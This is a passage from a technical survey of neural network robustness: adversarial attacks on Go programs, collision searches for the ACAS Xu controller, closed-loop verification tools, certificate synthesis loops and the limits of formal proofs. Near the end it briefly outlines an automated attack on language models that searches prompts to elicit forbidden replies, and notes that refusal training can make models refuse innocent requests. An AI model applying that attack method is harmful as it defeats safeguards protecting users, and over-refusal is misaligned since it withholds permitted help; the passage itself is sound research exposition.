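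A learned predictor cut the number of runs needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid and from 11,000 to 750 for driving. An inaccurate predictor does not bias the estimate as long as every case has some chance of being selected, but it can make a small sample misleading. If the final agent fails in a way that earlier versions did not, the predictor may rank those cases as safe. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside, which at most doubles the number of runs compared with random testing alone.

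These experiments are from 2018, and the exact savings are specific to the agents tested. A newer method, MADRID, searches for situations in which agents that play with or against others do badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes it as fast, with no need for gradients or training, and contrasts it with attacks that have to train an opponent first.

### Superhuman Go programs

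The best-known failures of this kind come from training an opponent against the agent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available. Their attacking program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights or gradients. It trained first against weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

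The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the attack lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the corrected program, and it exploited a different weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the capture.

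This cyclic attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. The attacking program otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help.

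KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attack stopped working. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. For the second defence, they alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, to see whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board.

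| Defence | Win rate of earlier attacks | Win rate of newly trained attacks | Positions examined per move against the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 network | 0% | 65% (cyclic) | 4,096 |
| | | 91% (a new trick) | 512 |
| Training on cyclic positions, May 2024 network | not listed | 56% (cyclic) | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Low single digits | 42% (cyclic) | 65,536 |
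| | | 81% (cyclic) | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (at 512 positions) | 78% (cyclic) | 65,536 |

In the new trick, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The attack took 6% of the computation used to train its target.

Retraining gave some protection. The attack that won 81% of games against the nine-round defence won only 4% once the defender examined 4,096 positions per move, and further training did not improve the attack. By contrast, the attack against the original KataGo had quickly become effective against deeper search. But a different attacker beat the same defended program in 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move, so the 4% figure understated the program's vulnerability.

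A win rate near zero for an old attack shows that the program has learned to beat that attack. After nine rounds of retraining, it still had not learned the general idea of a threatened ring, which a novice can learn in a few minutes. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no fundamental conflict between playing well and playing robustly, so the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy does not explain the failure. Each attack's win rate is a lower limit on how often the best possible attack would win. Nobody has a practical way to compute an upper limit, which would require a proof over a game with about 10^172 positions.

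The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. Later versions may resist attacks better, but their developers would need to test them against new attacks to show this.

### One decision at a time: ACAS Xu

Collision avoidance for aircraft involves far fewer numbers than a Go board, so a proof is more realistic. ACAS Xu is a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn. The networks that researchers verify under this name are a proposed replacement for the large lookup table in an early prototype. They compress the table by a factor of 1,000 and are not fitted to any aircraft in service.

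The proposal has 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. That network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and both speeds, and outputs either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn left or right.

In 2017, the SMT-based verifier Reluplex checked properties of single decisions by these networks. One property requires the network to advise a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The region is a range of distances, angles and speeds matching this description, and the margin is how far the best turn scores ahead of "clear of conflict". Such problems were a serious challenge at the time, but in the 2026 contest the leading verifier settled some of them in about two seconds.

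Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, explain why such proofs do not establish that the aircraft stay apart. The proven property does not cover how the aircraft moves after the advice, and the network may give different advice a second later. The network may also advise the right kind of turn too late.

### Searching backwards from a collision

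Bak and Tran therefore analysed whole encounters. They made the problem as easy for the system as they reasonably could by assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every instruction, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation. Each run had to begin with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the system's range.

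They searched from the collisions back to the start.

1. Divide all collision states into small cells. The first attempt used 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each cell, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the last instruction.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks at the grid points. Keep only the states from which a network would really have given that instruction.
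4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If no earlier states remain, the cell is unreachable. If the search gets beyond 60,760 feet, it has found an unsafe run.
5. Replay the run on the original networks without rounding. If there is no collision, use a finer grid.

The method only runs the networks and doesn't need to compute bounds on their neurons, so it works for networks of any size or type. It requires few inputs, because each additional input multiplies the number of grid points.

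Within about a minute, the search usually found a collision that also occurred without rounding. In one collision, as soon as the intruder came into range, the system told a slow aircraft to turn, but the aircraft could not get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°, which are the same direction.

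Engineers had judged the system partly by simulating 1.5 million encounters and comparing the number of near-collisions with and without it. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it. Bak and Tran repeated a simulation of that size 100 times under their own assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, collisions occurred in about one in 88,000 runs from random starts. With a changing altitude difference, the rate was about one in 21 million, and none of the collisions in 150 million random runs involved an aircraft faster than 343 feet per second. The backward search found a collision in that case with an aircraft flying at 964 feet per second.

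For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the search checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no unsafe run. This proved the system safe in that range, but only for the version that rounds its inputs. A developer could make the proof apply to the deployed system by building in the same rounding. The proof would still cover positions only at one-second intervals, and two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, between two checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

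### Following every run forwards

Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards, using reachability analysis. They start with the set of initial states, bound the controller's possible outputs, compute a set containing every state the system could reach before the next decision, and repeat from that set. Each step can add states that the system can't actually reach, so the next step starts from a set that is already too large.

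The position controller with w = 1.2 shows how quickly this can happen. From any x between 0.5 and 0.9, the next position is exactly 0.9. A verifier that uses plain intervals adds the range of x, 0.5 to 0.9, to the range of the output, 0 to 0.4, and gets a next position between 0.5 and 1.3. One step later it gets 0.1 to 1.7. The interval has doubled in width at each step, although the true set is a single point. If the verifier instead records that the output equals 0.9 − x, the x terms cancel and it gets exactly 0.9.

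Current tools keep such links by using more elaborate sets. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with polynomials that describe the physical motion. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of a yearly comparison of tools on closed-loop systems with neural network controllers. The report covers CROWN-Reach, CORA, JuliaReach and immrax.

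| Problem | Controller's hidden neurons | Length of run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 5 layers of 20 | 5 s, 50 decisions | Proved by all four tools in at most 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor holding its altitude (12 state variables) | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s, 50 decisions | Proved by CORA in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 min; JuliaReach undecided |
| Aeroplane (12 state variables) | not listed | 2 s, 20 decisions | Three tools found violations, in 2 to 7 s |
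| Pole balanced on a cart | not listed | 10 s, 500 decisions | CORA proved it for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s, 40 decisions | Unsolved |

No controller in the comparison has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The open-loop contest of the same year included proofs for a network with 138 million weights, though these covered only a single decision. Sasaki and colleagues kept the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025, and the set of solved problems barely changed. The main progress was in speed. JuliaReach's time for one problem fell from 232 to 66 seconds after its developers reworked the software.

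The number of decisions a controller makes can affect the difficulty of verification more than the size of its network. The pole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and CORA proved the property only after the range of each of the four starting values was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. For the docking problem, simulated runs looked stable, but the set of states CORA computed grew out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the property itself, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach proved the property after the range of starting speeds was halved.

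Splitting the starting set keeps the bounds tighter but requires more runs. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 parts. Training can reduce the need for splitting. In a navigation problem, two controllers with the same layout had to guide a robot around an obstacle. One was trained on sets of states and the other on single points. CORA verified the set-trained controller in 2.3 seconds and the other in 412 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 22 and 135 seconds, respectively, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller.

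Closed-loop counterexamples need more checking than those for a single decision, because simulations of continuous motion are approximate. A run that appears to violate the property in simulation might not violate it in the exact model. CORA searches for a violating run by random simulation, then repeats that run with guaranteed bounds to confirm the violation.

The result also depends on assumptions about everything outside the network. The comparison includes VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. After most instructions the pilot may choose among several accelerations, but the tools used a fixed rule for choosing one to simplify the problem. With the same networks and an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and found a violation if the pilot picks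 the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Three choices at each of ten steps allow up to 59,049 sequences, and a proof for one rule does not cover all of them.

The controller's timing makes a similar difference. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and under that assumption it found a violation with the same network.

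None of these tools proved a property over the full set of starting states for runs longer than 20 seconds, though JuliaReach proved one for 40 seconds on the reduced docking problem. A guarantee without a time limit needs a different kind of proof, such as a certificate that developers train together with the controller until a verifier can prove it.

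## Repeating attack, retraining and proof until the property holds

A certificate can turn a question about runs of unlimited length into a question about single steps. With w = 1.2, the position controller from the previous section stays in its range because no single step from inside the range leads outside it.

For most systems nobody knows in advance which set of states has this property, so developers train a network to describe one. Training gets the set only approximately right, yet a single state that leads outside it breaks the guarantee. Developers therefore combine the three families in a loop:

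1. Train the network on ordinary data.
2. Attack it, add the counterexamples to the training data and retrain, until the attack finds almost nothing.
3. Run a verifier. If it proves the property, stop.
4. If it returns a counterexample, add that to the data and go back to step 2.

This loop of attack, retraining and proof is usually called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) points out that the training step does not have to be sound, because the verifier is. Poor training can waste time but can't produce a false proof. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) finds that combining training with verification works surprisingly well for many kinds of certificate, and describes FOSSIL, a tool that automates the process.

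### The loop on the example network

Suppose training can change only w, which starts at 1.2, and the data include x = 1.5, which belongs to the other class. PGD starting at x = 0 finds no counterexample. The verifier then finds x = 1, where the margin is −0.1, and the developer adds this input to the data with its correct label.

Retraining on the two examples until the loss stops falling makes the failure worse. A change in w moves the margin at x = 1.5 twice as far as the margin at x = 1, so the older example, x = 1.5, has more influence on training and w settles at 1.53. The margin at x = 1 is now −0.27. PGD misses this failure again, but the verifier finds it, and a second copy of x = 1 is added to the training data. The two copies balance the older example, and w settles at 0.73. Both inputs are now on the correct side with a margin of 0.13, and the linear relaxation proves the property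 with a lower bound of 0.1.

Training on the counterexample alone, at the learning rate used earlier, would have made the property hold after eight updates, but after 25 updates w would have been below 0.6 and the network would have misclassified x = 1.5.

### Why the loop may never end

Each round adds a finite number of counterexamples from a region that usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the process is not guaranteed to end. The network may also have no weights that satisfy the property, for example because it is too small.

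Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, list four ways in which their own loop can fail:

- The attack keeps finding counterexamples, perhaps because retraining on new ones undoes the repair of old ones.
- The attack finds nothing, but every proof attempt turns up another counterexample.
- The proof takes longer than the time limit.
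- The safe set shrinks until it is empty.

An empty set passes the verifier's checks because it contains no state that could leave it. A successful proof therefore means little until the developer measures the size of the proved set.

A verifier that returns "unknown" gives the developer no counterexample to train on. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) deals with this by adding training data from the parts of the state space where the verifier could not prove the property.

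Retraining can also do harm if the counterexamples carry wrong labels. *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems* (Liu, 2023) reports an experiment on predicting what a person working beside a robot intends to do. A small change to a recorded movement can turn reaching into assembling, so the model's prediction for a "counterexample" may be correct. Training on such inputs with their original labels reduced accuracy to 58.5% after 5,000 passes through the data, compared with 81.6% for ordinary training. When experts checked the labels and the method expanded the data step by step, accuracy reached 92.0%. Ordinary training had peaked at 85.9% after 1,000 passes and then overfitted, so a fairer estimate of the gain is about six points.

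### Cersyve: nine control tasks

Yang and colleagues built Cersyve, which consists of tools that run the loop and nine simulated control tasks with two to six state variables each. For each task, they train a network V and define the safe set as the states x where V(x) ≤ 0. The verifier must prove that every state in this set obeys the safety limit, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle, and that the next state is also in the set.

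The first stage trains V to approximately satisfy the equation that defines the ideal safe set. The next stage is adversarial training, which runs a thousand attacks at a time. The loop calls the verifier, a mixed-integer solver, only when these attacks find hardly any counterexamples, because a failed proof attempt takes longer than a batch of attacks and yields only one counterexample.

The final, fine-tuned certificates passed on all nine tasks. Six of them show the range of difficulty:

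| Task (state variables) | Proof attempts | Retraining time | Final proof | Share of truly safe states covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 1 | 31 s | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Quadrotor (4) | 1 | 55 s | 2.9 s | 91% |
| Pole balanced on a cart (4) | 1 | 83 s | 172 s | 40% |
| Point mass avoiding an obstacle (4) | 4 | 322 s | 48 s | 59% |
| Robot dog (5) | 2 | 334 s | 312 s | 87% |
| Robot arm (6) | 15 | 854 s | 5.5 s | 40% |

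The first proof attempt succeeded on five of the nine tasks, so training against the attack had been enough for those. On the other four, a total of 21 attempts failed. According to Yang and colleagues, each failure means that counterexamples remained which the attack could no longer find. A developer who stopped when the attack found no more counterexamples would have accepted a false certificate on those four tasks.

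The best evidence on the pre-trained certificates comes from the 2026 verification contest, whose Cersyve benchmark uses a pre-trained and a fine-tuned network for each task. Ladner and colleagues report that the leading tools proved six of the 12 properties and refuted the other six. This split is consistent with every pre-trained certificate failing and every fine-tuned one holding, although the totals do not identify the networks. Three tools that rely mainly on search or simple bounds found all six violations but did not prove any of the properties.

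Yang and colleagues also removed or replaced three components, one at a time. The first is a training penalty on ReLUs that switch between neighbouring states, which leaves the solver fewer cases to split. The second is a version of the PGD attack that turns and searches along the edge of the safe set, where ordinary PGD gets stuck because its steps point out of the set. The third is a loss term that pulls states back into the set if they obey the limit and lead into it.

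| Component removed | What was lost |
|---|---|
| Penalty on switching ReLUs | Three of the nine tasks ran past the two-hour limit. With the penalty, their final proofs took 3 to 312 seconds |
| Search along the edge (replaced by PGD that shortens its steps) | The robot arm used up all 100,000 training rounds without a proof. Retraining for a unicycle task took 3,964 seconds instead of 175 |
| Term that enlarges the safe set | Coverage fell from 40% to 1% for the balanced pole and from 40% to zero for the robot arm |

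A weak attack can thus prevent the loop from finishing even when its verifier is complete. These comparisons weaken the attack or slow the proof without removing either, so they do not measure how far a loop would get with only one of them.

The proofs also depend on the model of the system. For seven of the nine tasks, Yang and colleagues replaced nonlinear dynamics or safety limits with small neural networks that the solver could handle. The guarantee applies to those approximations, but the real robot may move differently.

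### CT-BaB: training on the verifier's own bounds

Cersyve's certificates show that a system stays safe, but not that it reaches its target. A Lyapunov function gives every state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers this number by at least a fixed fraction, the system converges to the target from any starting state in the certified region.

The property for a Lyapunov function V and a controller is

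V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(state), with κ > 0,

for every state where V is below a chosen level, and the next state must also stay inside the box of states under study. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train V and the controller together. Their method, CT-BaB, differs from the usual loop in what it trains on. Earlier methods trained on individual counterexamples, which left networks with few visible failures but loose bounds, so the final proof was slow. CT-BaB puts the bounds themselves into the loss, as certified training does for classifiers.

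One bound over the whole box would be far too loose, so CT-BaB divides the box into smaller ones and treats each as a training example:

1. Compute a linear-relaxation bound on the worst violation in each small box, and train to push it below zero. A PGD term with a very small weight helps to remove real counterexamples early.
2. After each pass, split every box that remains unproved in two, along the dimension that gives the lowest loss.
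3. When training ends, hand the boxes to α,β-CROWN, which splits the unproved ones further until the proof is complete.

Another loss term rewards a large certified region, because otherwise V could satisfy the property by being above the chosen level almost everywhere.

Shi and colleagues compared CT-BaB with the best earlier method, a counterexample loop published the same year. Each cell lists the earlier method first.

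| System | Volume of the verified region | Time for the proof | Training and proof together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 239 → 505 | 33 s → 1.8 s | 8.9 min → 1.7 min |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 3.29 → 54.39 | 1.1 h → 49 s | 1.24 h → 1.51 h |
| Quadrotor that must estimate its state from sensors | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ → 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 h → 0.8 h | 9.0 h → 2.8 h |

The proof for the planar quadrotor was 80 times faster, but training took so much longer that the total time increased. On the sensor-based quadrotor, the proof time saved was greater than the training time added.

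Shi and colleagues describe that last region as 164 times larger. In eight dimensions, making a region about 1.9 times as wide in each dimension increases its volume by that much. The larger region still covers only about 0.1% of the box of states under study, compared with about 1% for the planar quadrotor and 88% for the pendulum. A developer would have to check that the vehicle always starts inside the certified part.

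α,β-CROWN finished the proof for the sensor-based quadrotor in 0.8 hours when it used the boxes from training, but had not finished after 12 hours without them. This comparison isolates the effect of the boxes. Training had produced about 20 million boxes and left 6% of them unproved, and the verifier still had to examine 2.7 billion subproblems. The cause of the larger regions is harder to identify, because CT-BaB changed the loss, the splitting and the term for region size together.

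The controllers have only eight neurons in each hidden layer, and the property has at most eight inputs in any system. Shi and colleagues note that the final proof can still fail, and that the developer can then resume training. They also note that the method may not work at all on a system with too many dimensions.

### Aviation and staged processes

Aviation regulators require evidence before a component flies. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), a joint study of how formal methods could supply part of that evidence for learned components. Its main example was a convolutional network that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings, so that an airline can schedule maintenance.

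In the 2026 verification contest, seven tools settled all 62 properties of Collins's networks for this task, proving 45 and refuting 17. SobolBox, which only searches, also found all 17 violations, so on this benchmark, proof found no failure that search had missed. Proof did settle the other 45 properties, while SobolBox gave an answer for only one of them. The contest does not compare either method with the tests an aircraft supplier would run anyway, so it can't show what formal methods would add to those tests.

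Guidance has developed since ForMuLA, but it still does not require proof. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in aviation.

*On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, by Khedher, Awadid and colleagues, recommends a different order for industrial developers. Developers start with formal evaluation, use attacks if the network is too complex or has too many inputs for a proof, and improve robustness by adversarial training or other defences if the attacks succeed.

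Starting with proof makes sense for a small network, where a verifier may settle the question in seconds. For a large network, it wastes time on properties that a quick attack would refute, so most contest tools attack first. The more serious problem is that retraining, the third stage, produces new weights, and none of the earlier results apply to them. The developer must therefore return to the first stage, because a single pass would deliver a model that nobody had evaluated.

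None of this work reports how often a deployed system failed before and after its developers adopted such a loop. Cersyve and CT-BaB used simulations, and the contest used files. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb, 2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and found limited real-world validation and poor integration of formal methods into training.

The closest case to field evidence is the robot dog, where an earlier team had used an unverified network as a safety filter on a real robot. Yang and colleagues found a starting state that this network classed as safe and their verified network classed as unsafe. From that state, the robot's control policy broke the distance limit. They showed this on a recorded or simulated path and did not count accidents in use.

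### When the model changes

A proof covers one set of weights. The margin determines how much an update can change them before the property fails. If the loop on the example network stopped at w = 0.995, the lowest margin would be 0.0025, and raising w by 0.005 would break the property. At w = 0.73, the developer could raise it by up to 0.27.

Repeating the proof after each update is safe, but for some models it takes too much computation or requires data that the developer no longer has. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies in advance a region of weights in which the property holds. The method searches for the largest region it can certify, using bounds that cover every choice of weights in the region. If a later update would leave the region, the method moves the weights back to a nearby point inside it. The guarantee holds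 whatever data or training algorithm produced the update.

For the example network, a developer could certify every w from 0 to 0.99. An update that would set w to 1.1 would then set it to 0.99 instead. If the network must also keep classifying x = 1.5 correctly, w has to stay above 0.6, so the permitted range narrows to weights above 0.6 and up to 0.99. The method handles a sequence of tasks in the same way, so each new requirement can only shrink the permitted range. If a new task needs w = 1.2, the developer has to choose between teaching the network that task and keeping the old property.

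The guarantee is also weaker than the ones Cersyve and CT-BaB are designed to provide. In their experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues limit the average error on an earlier task. They estimate that error from a finite sample, so the limit holds with a stated probability. An updated model could stay within the limit and still fail on an input where the old model was provably safe. A developer who needs the worst-case property must certify it over the region of weights or run the verifier again on the new weights.

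## Failures that the written property does not cover

Together, attacks, retraining and proof can at most produce a network that satisfies the written property. If that property differs from what people need, a network proven to satisfy it can still fail dangerously, and a counterexample to the property can be harmless.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, divide the argument for a safe system into three claims:

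1. The network satisfies a property stated in numbers.
2. Any network with this property treats the real objects behind the numbers correctly.
3. If the network treats those objects correctly, the whole system is safe.

A verifier proves only claim 1. Claim 2 is difficult because most lists of numbers do not represent anything. Suppose a developer encodes the answer to a yes/no question on a form as 1 or 0. Restricting the input to those two values slows verification, so developers usually allow any value from 0 to 1. The verifier may then report a failure at 0.97, which does not correspond to either answer. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap.

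### Proved robust and still wrong

With w = 0.8, the example network provably has a positive margin for every x from −1 to 1. If a faulty sensor sends x = −2, the margin is −0.1 and the network gives the wrong class. The proof is still correct because it covers only inputs from −1 to 1.

Everyday changes to a photograph can also take it outside the usual region. With pixel values from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 allows each value to change by at most 0.031. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white where a black area meets a white one, a change of 1, or 32 times the limit. Fog mixes some white into every pixel. A black pixel rises by the share of white, so the region covers fog only up to 3.1% white. A network proved robust at this ε may still cope well with shifts and fog, but the developer has to test that separately.

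A classifier also fails on objects that belong to none of its classes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and none of them is "bridge", so a classifier trained on it must assign an image of a bridge to a wrong class. A verifier can still prove that this wrong answer is stable under every small perturbation.

### Counterexamples that are not mistakes

Some handwritten zeros look much like sixes. If a slight change to such an image switches the network's answer from 0 to 6, the network violates the robustness property, although a person would accept either answer. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, measures how often this happens. They ran α,β-CROWN on a small MNIST network with ε = 0.03 and obtained 695 counterexamples from about 1,000 images. Nine other classifiers then labelled each counterexample. Afzal and colleagues counted a counterexample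 as a false positive if at least three of these classifiers agreed with the network's new answer. They found 48, or 6.9% of the counterexamples.

The nine classifiers had labelled 48 of the 695 counterexamples as false positives. A check by eye found that 13 of those 48 were real mistakes and that 44 of the other 647 were not. The corrected count is 79 false positives, or 11.4% (the paper prints 12.86%). The classifiers had found only 35 of these, so a vote among networks is a poor substitute for a person here. On one CIFAR-10 network, the same check found 35 false positives out of 615, or 5.7%.

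Afzal and colleagues then changed the property. If the nine classifiers accepted both 0 and 6 for the original image, only a different answer, such as 8, counted as a failure. The number of images proved robust rose by only 13, from 294, and 22 of the remaining 682 counterexamples were still false positives. Most of the 79 regions therefore seem to have also contained a real mistake. For this network, the original property exaggerated the number of failures only slightly, but many of the counterexamples it produced would have been useless for finding out what was wrong. They would also have been bad training data, as mislabelled counterexamples were in Liu's experiment on people working beside a robot.

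### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate gives a distance within which the predicted class cannot change, but the predicted class may be wrong. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct predictions, which requires the true labels. A deployed system receives unlabelled images, and some of its wrong answers will have valid certificates. For instance, with w = 1.2, the example network misclassifies x = 1 and gives the same answer at every point within 0.1 of it. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input would have a certificate for all of them.

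Cullen and colleagues also object to certificates on practical grounds. An attacker may rotate the image, which certificates for pixel changes are unlikely to cover. An attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search. A company that reads "guaranteed robust" may drop other protections, a result they call security theatre.

They consider the reply that partial protection is better than none, and answer that misplaced confidence could outweigh the benefit, but they do not measure this harm. A stronger reply follows from the geometry. Suppose an image arrives with a certificate of radius r, and the attacker could have moved it by at most ε, with ε no larger than r. The original image then lies inside the certified region, so the model would have given it the same class. In the example, an attacker can move the input from 0.85, where the network is right, to 1, where it is wrong.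 This move of 0.15 is longer than the certified radius of 0.1, as it must be to change the class.

A large enough certificate therefore rules out a successful attack if the deployer knows the attacker's limit. An engineer may know the largest error of a sensor, for example. A website that accepts uploaded pictures has no such limit because the uploader can alter them in any way, so the objections of Cullen and colleagues still apply there.

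### Regions built from camera movement and paraphrases

If the usual region is wrong, a developer can try to describe the real change instead. Ladner and colleagues include several such attempts in the 2026 verification contest.

In the MetaRoom benchmark, a network sorts indoor objects into 20 classes while a robot's camera moves slightly. The benchmark uses a dense 3D scan of a room to compute the images that the camera would record during the movement. The lowest and highest values of each pixel across these images define the input region.

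The benchmark lets 5,376 numbers vary independently, although in reality one number, the camera's position, determines the whole image. When an edge moves across two neighbouring pixels, one may darken while the other brightens, but the region also includes images in which both are dark. A counterexample can therefore be a picture that no camera position would produce. The ranges widen as the movement grows, which is probably one reason the movements are so small, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. If the image's 56 columns spanned 56 degrees, that rotation would shift the picture by 1/4,000 of a column. Covering one degree would take 2,000 such regions, which would still leave out changes in lighting and people walking past.

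Another benchmark keeps the pixels linked by placing a generative network in front of a digit classifier. The generative network generates slanted versions of a digit, and the verifier bounds the two networks together, so the region contains only images that the first network can generate. But that network was trained on examples, and the proof does not cover any slant it cannot reproduce.

The safeNLP benchmark attempts something similar with language. European Union law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine when a user asks, so the chatbot has to recognise the question however the user phrases it. The benchmark's designers proceed as follows:

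1. Take a sentence that asks the question, and create variants with changed characters, changed words or, with the help of a language model, different wording.
2. Convert each variant into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning. Here the list has 30 numbers.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all the embeddings.
4. Verify that a small classifier recognises every point in the box as the question.

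A second set of sentences covers risky medical queries. α,β-CROWN settled every problem in the benchmark, but its proofs and violations are about embeddings and don't translate directly into sentences. A proof covers only the embeddings inside a box, and a user may choose a wording so unlike the variants that its embedding lies outside. A box around two sentences whose embeddings differ in all 30 numbers has about a billion corners, only two of which are known to correspond to sentences. A violation at any other point may correspond to no text, or to a text with another meaning. The proof also doesn't cover the much larger network that computes the embeddings, or what the chatbot does after the classifier recognises the question.

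### Relations between inputs and between networks

Some requirements concern how two outputs relate. The contest's original file format, VNN-LIB 1.0, could refer to only one network with one input and one output. Developers got around this by merging several copies into one large network, but the merged file was no longer the one they would deploy. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a version that can refer to several networks. A developer can declare that two of them are identical, or that they have the same layout with different weights, and the verifier can then reuse bounds from one for the other. The format can also refer to values inside a network.

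One use is comparing a network before and after retraining. Suppose retraining changes w in the example network from 0.8 to 0.73. The two margins differ by 0.07·ReLU(x − 0.5), which is at most 0.035 between −1 and 1. The old margin was never below 0.1, so the new one is never below 0.065, and the property proved for the old network also holds for the new one. If the old network had a fault, a new network proved to behave almost identically would have it too.

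Global robustness is a property of all pairs of nearby inputs, including inputs far from any test image. No useful classifier can satisfy its simplest form, because two inputs on either side of a class boundary must get different answers, however close they are. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a version that permits changes of class near the boundary. For the example network, this version could require that whenever |m(x)| exceeds ε, no change to x of up to ε alters the class. With w = 1.2 this holds for every x, since the margin never changes faster than its input. Yet the same network misclassifies x = 1. This property only constrains how answers change between inputs, so a separate property is needed to specify which answers are correct.

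The new format also does not determine which inputs matter. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network will encounter in service usually have no precise definition. Developers approximate them with small regions around known examples and leave the space between those regions unchecked.

### Why "harmless" has no margin

For a language model, both the region and the margin are problematic. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 (2019) has 50,257 of them, so there are about 10^47 possible ten-token texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only run the model would have to try all of them in the worst case. The verifier needs a region with structure it can use, such as every text that fits a given grammar.

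To prove a model harmless, a developer would also need a function that is positive exactly when a reply is harmless, and there is no agreed function of this kind. The same dosage table may help a nurse and endanger someone in crisis, and a harmless-looking answer may complete a dangerous plan whose other parts came from elsewhere. Developers often use a second model to score the replies. This score is a learned function with its own counterexamples, so a proof based on it would establish only that the second model scores every reply covered by the proof as harmless.

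An attack can work with an imperfect score. An attacker can search for prompts that make a forbidden reply more likely, read the replies, and discard any for which the score was misleading. This is why automated attacks on language models, such as those *Claudini* describes, have advanced without a definition of harm. A proof, however, requires a score that is right for every reply the model could give.

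In adversarial training, the developer can train the model to refuse the same prompts, run the attack again and repeat. This can block known attacks and close variants, but the Go programs described earlier show that it may provide little evidence of robustness to new ones. When the score flags innocent requests, overtraining on refusals also teaches the model to refuse those.

### What has been proved about text models

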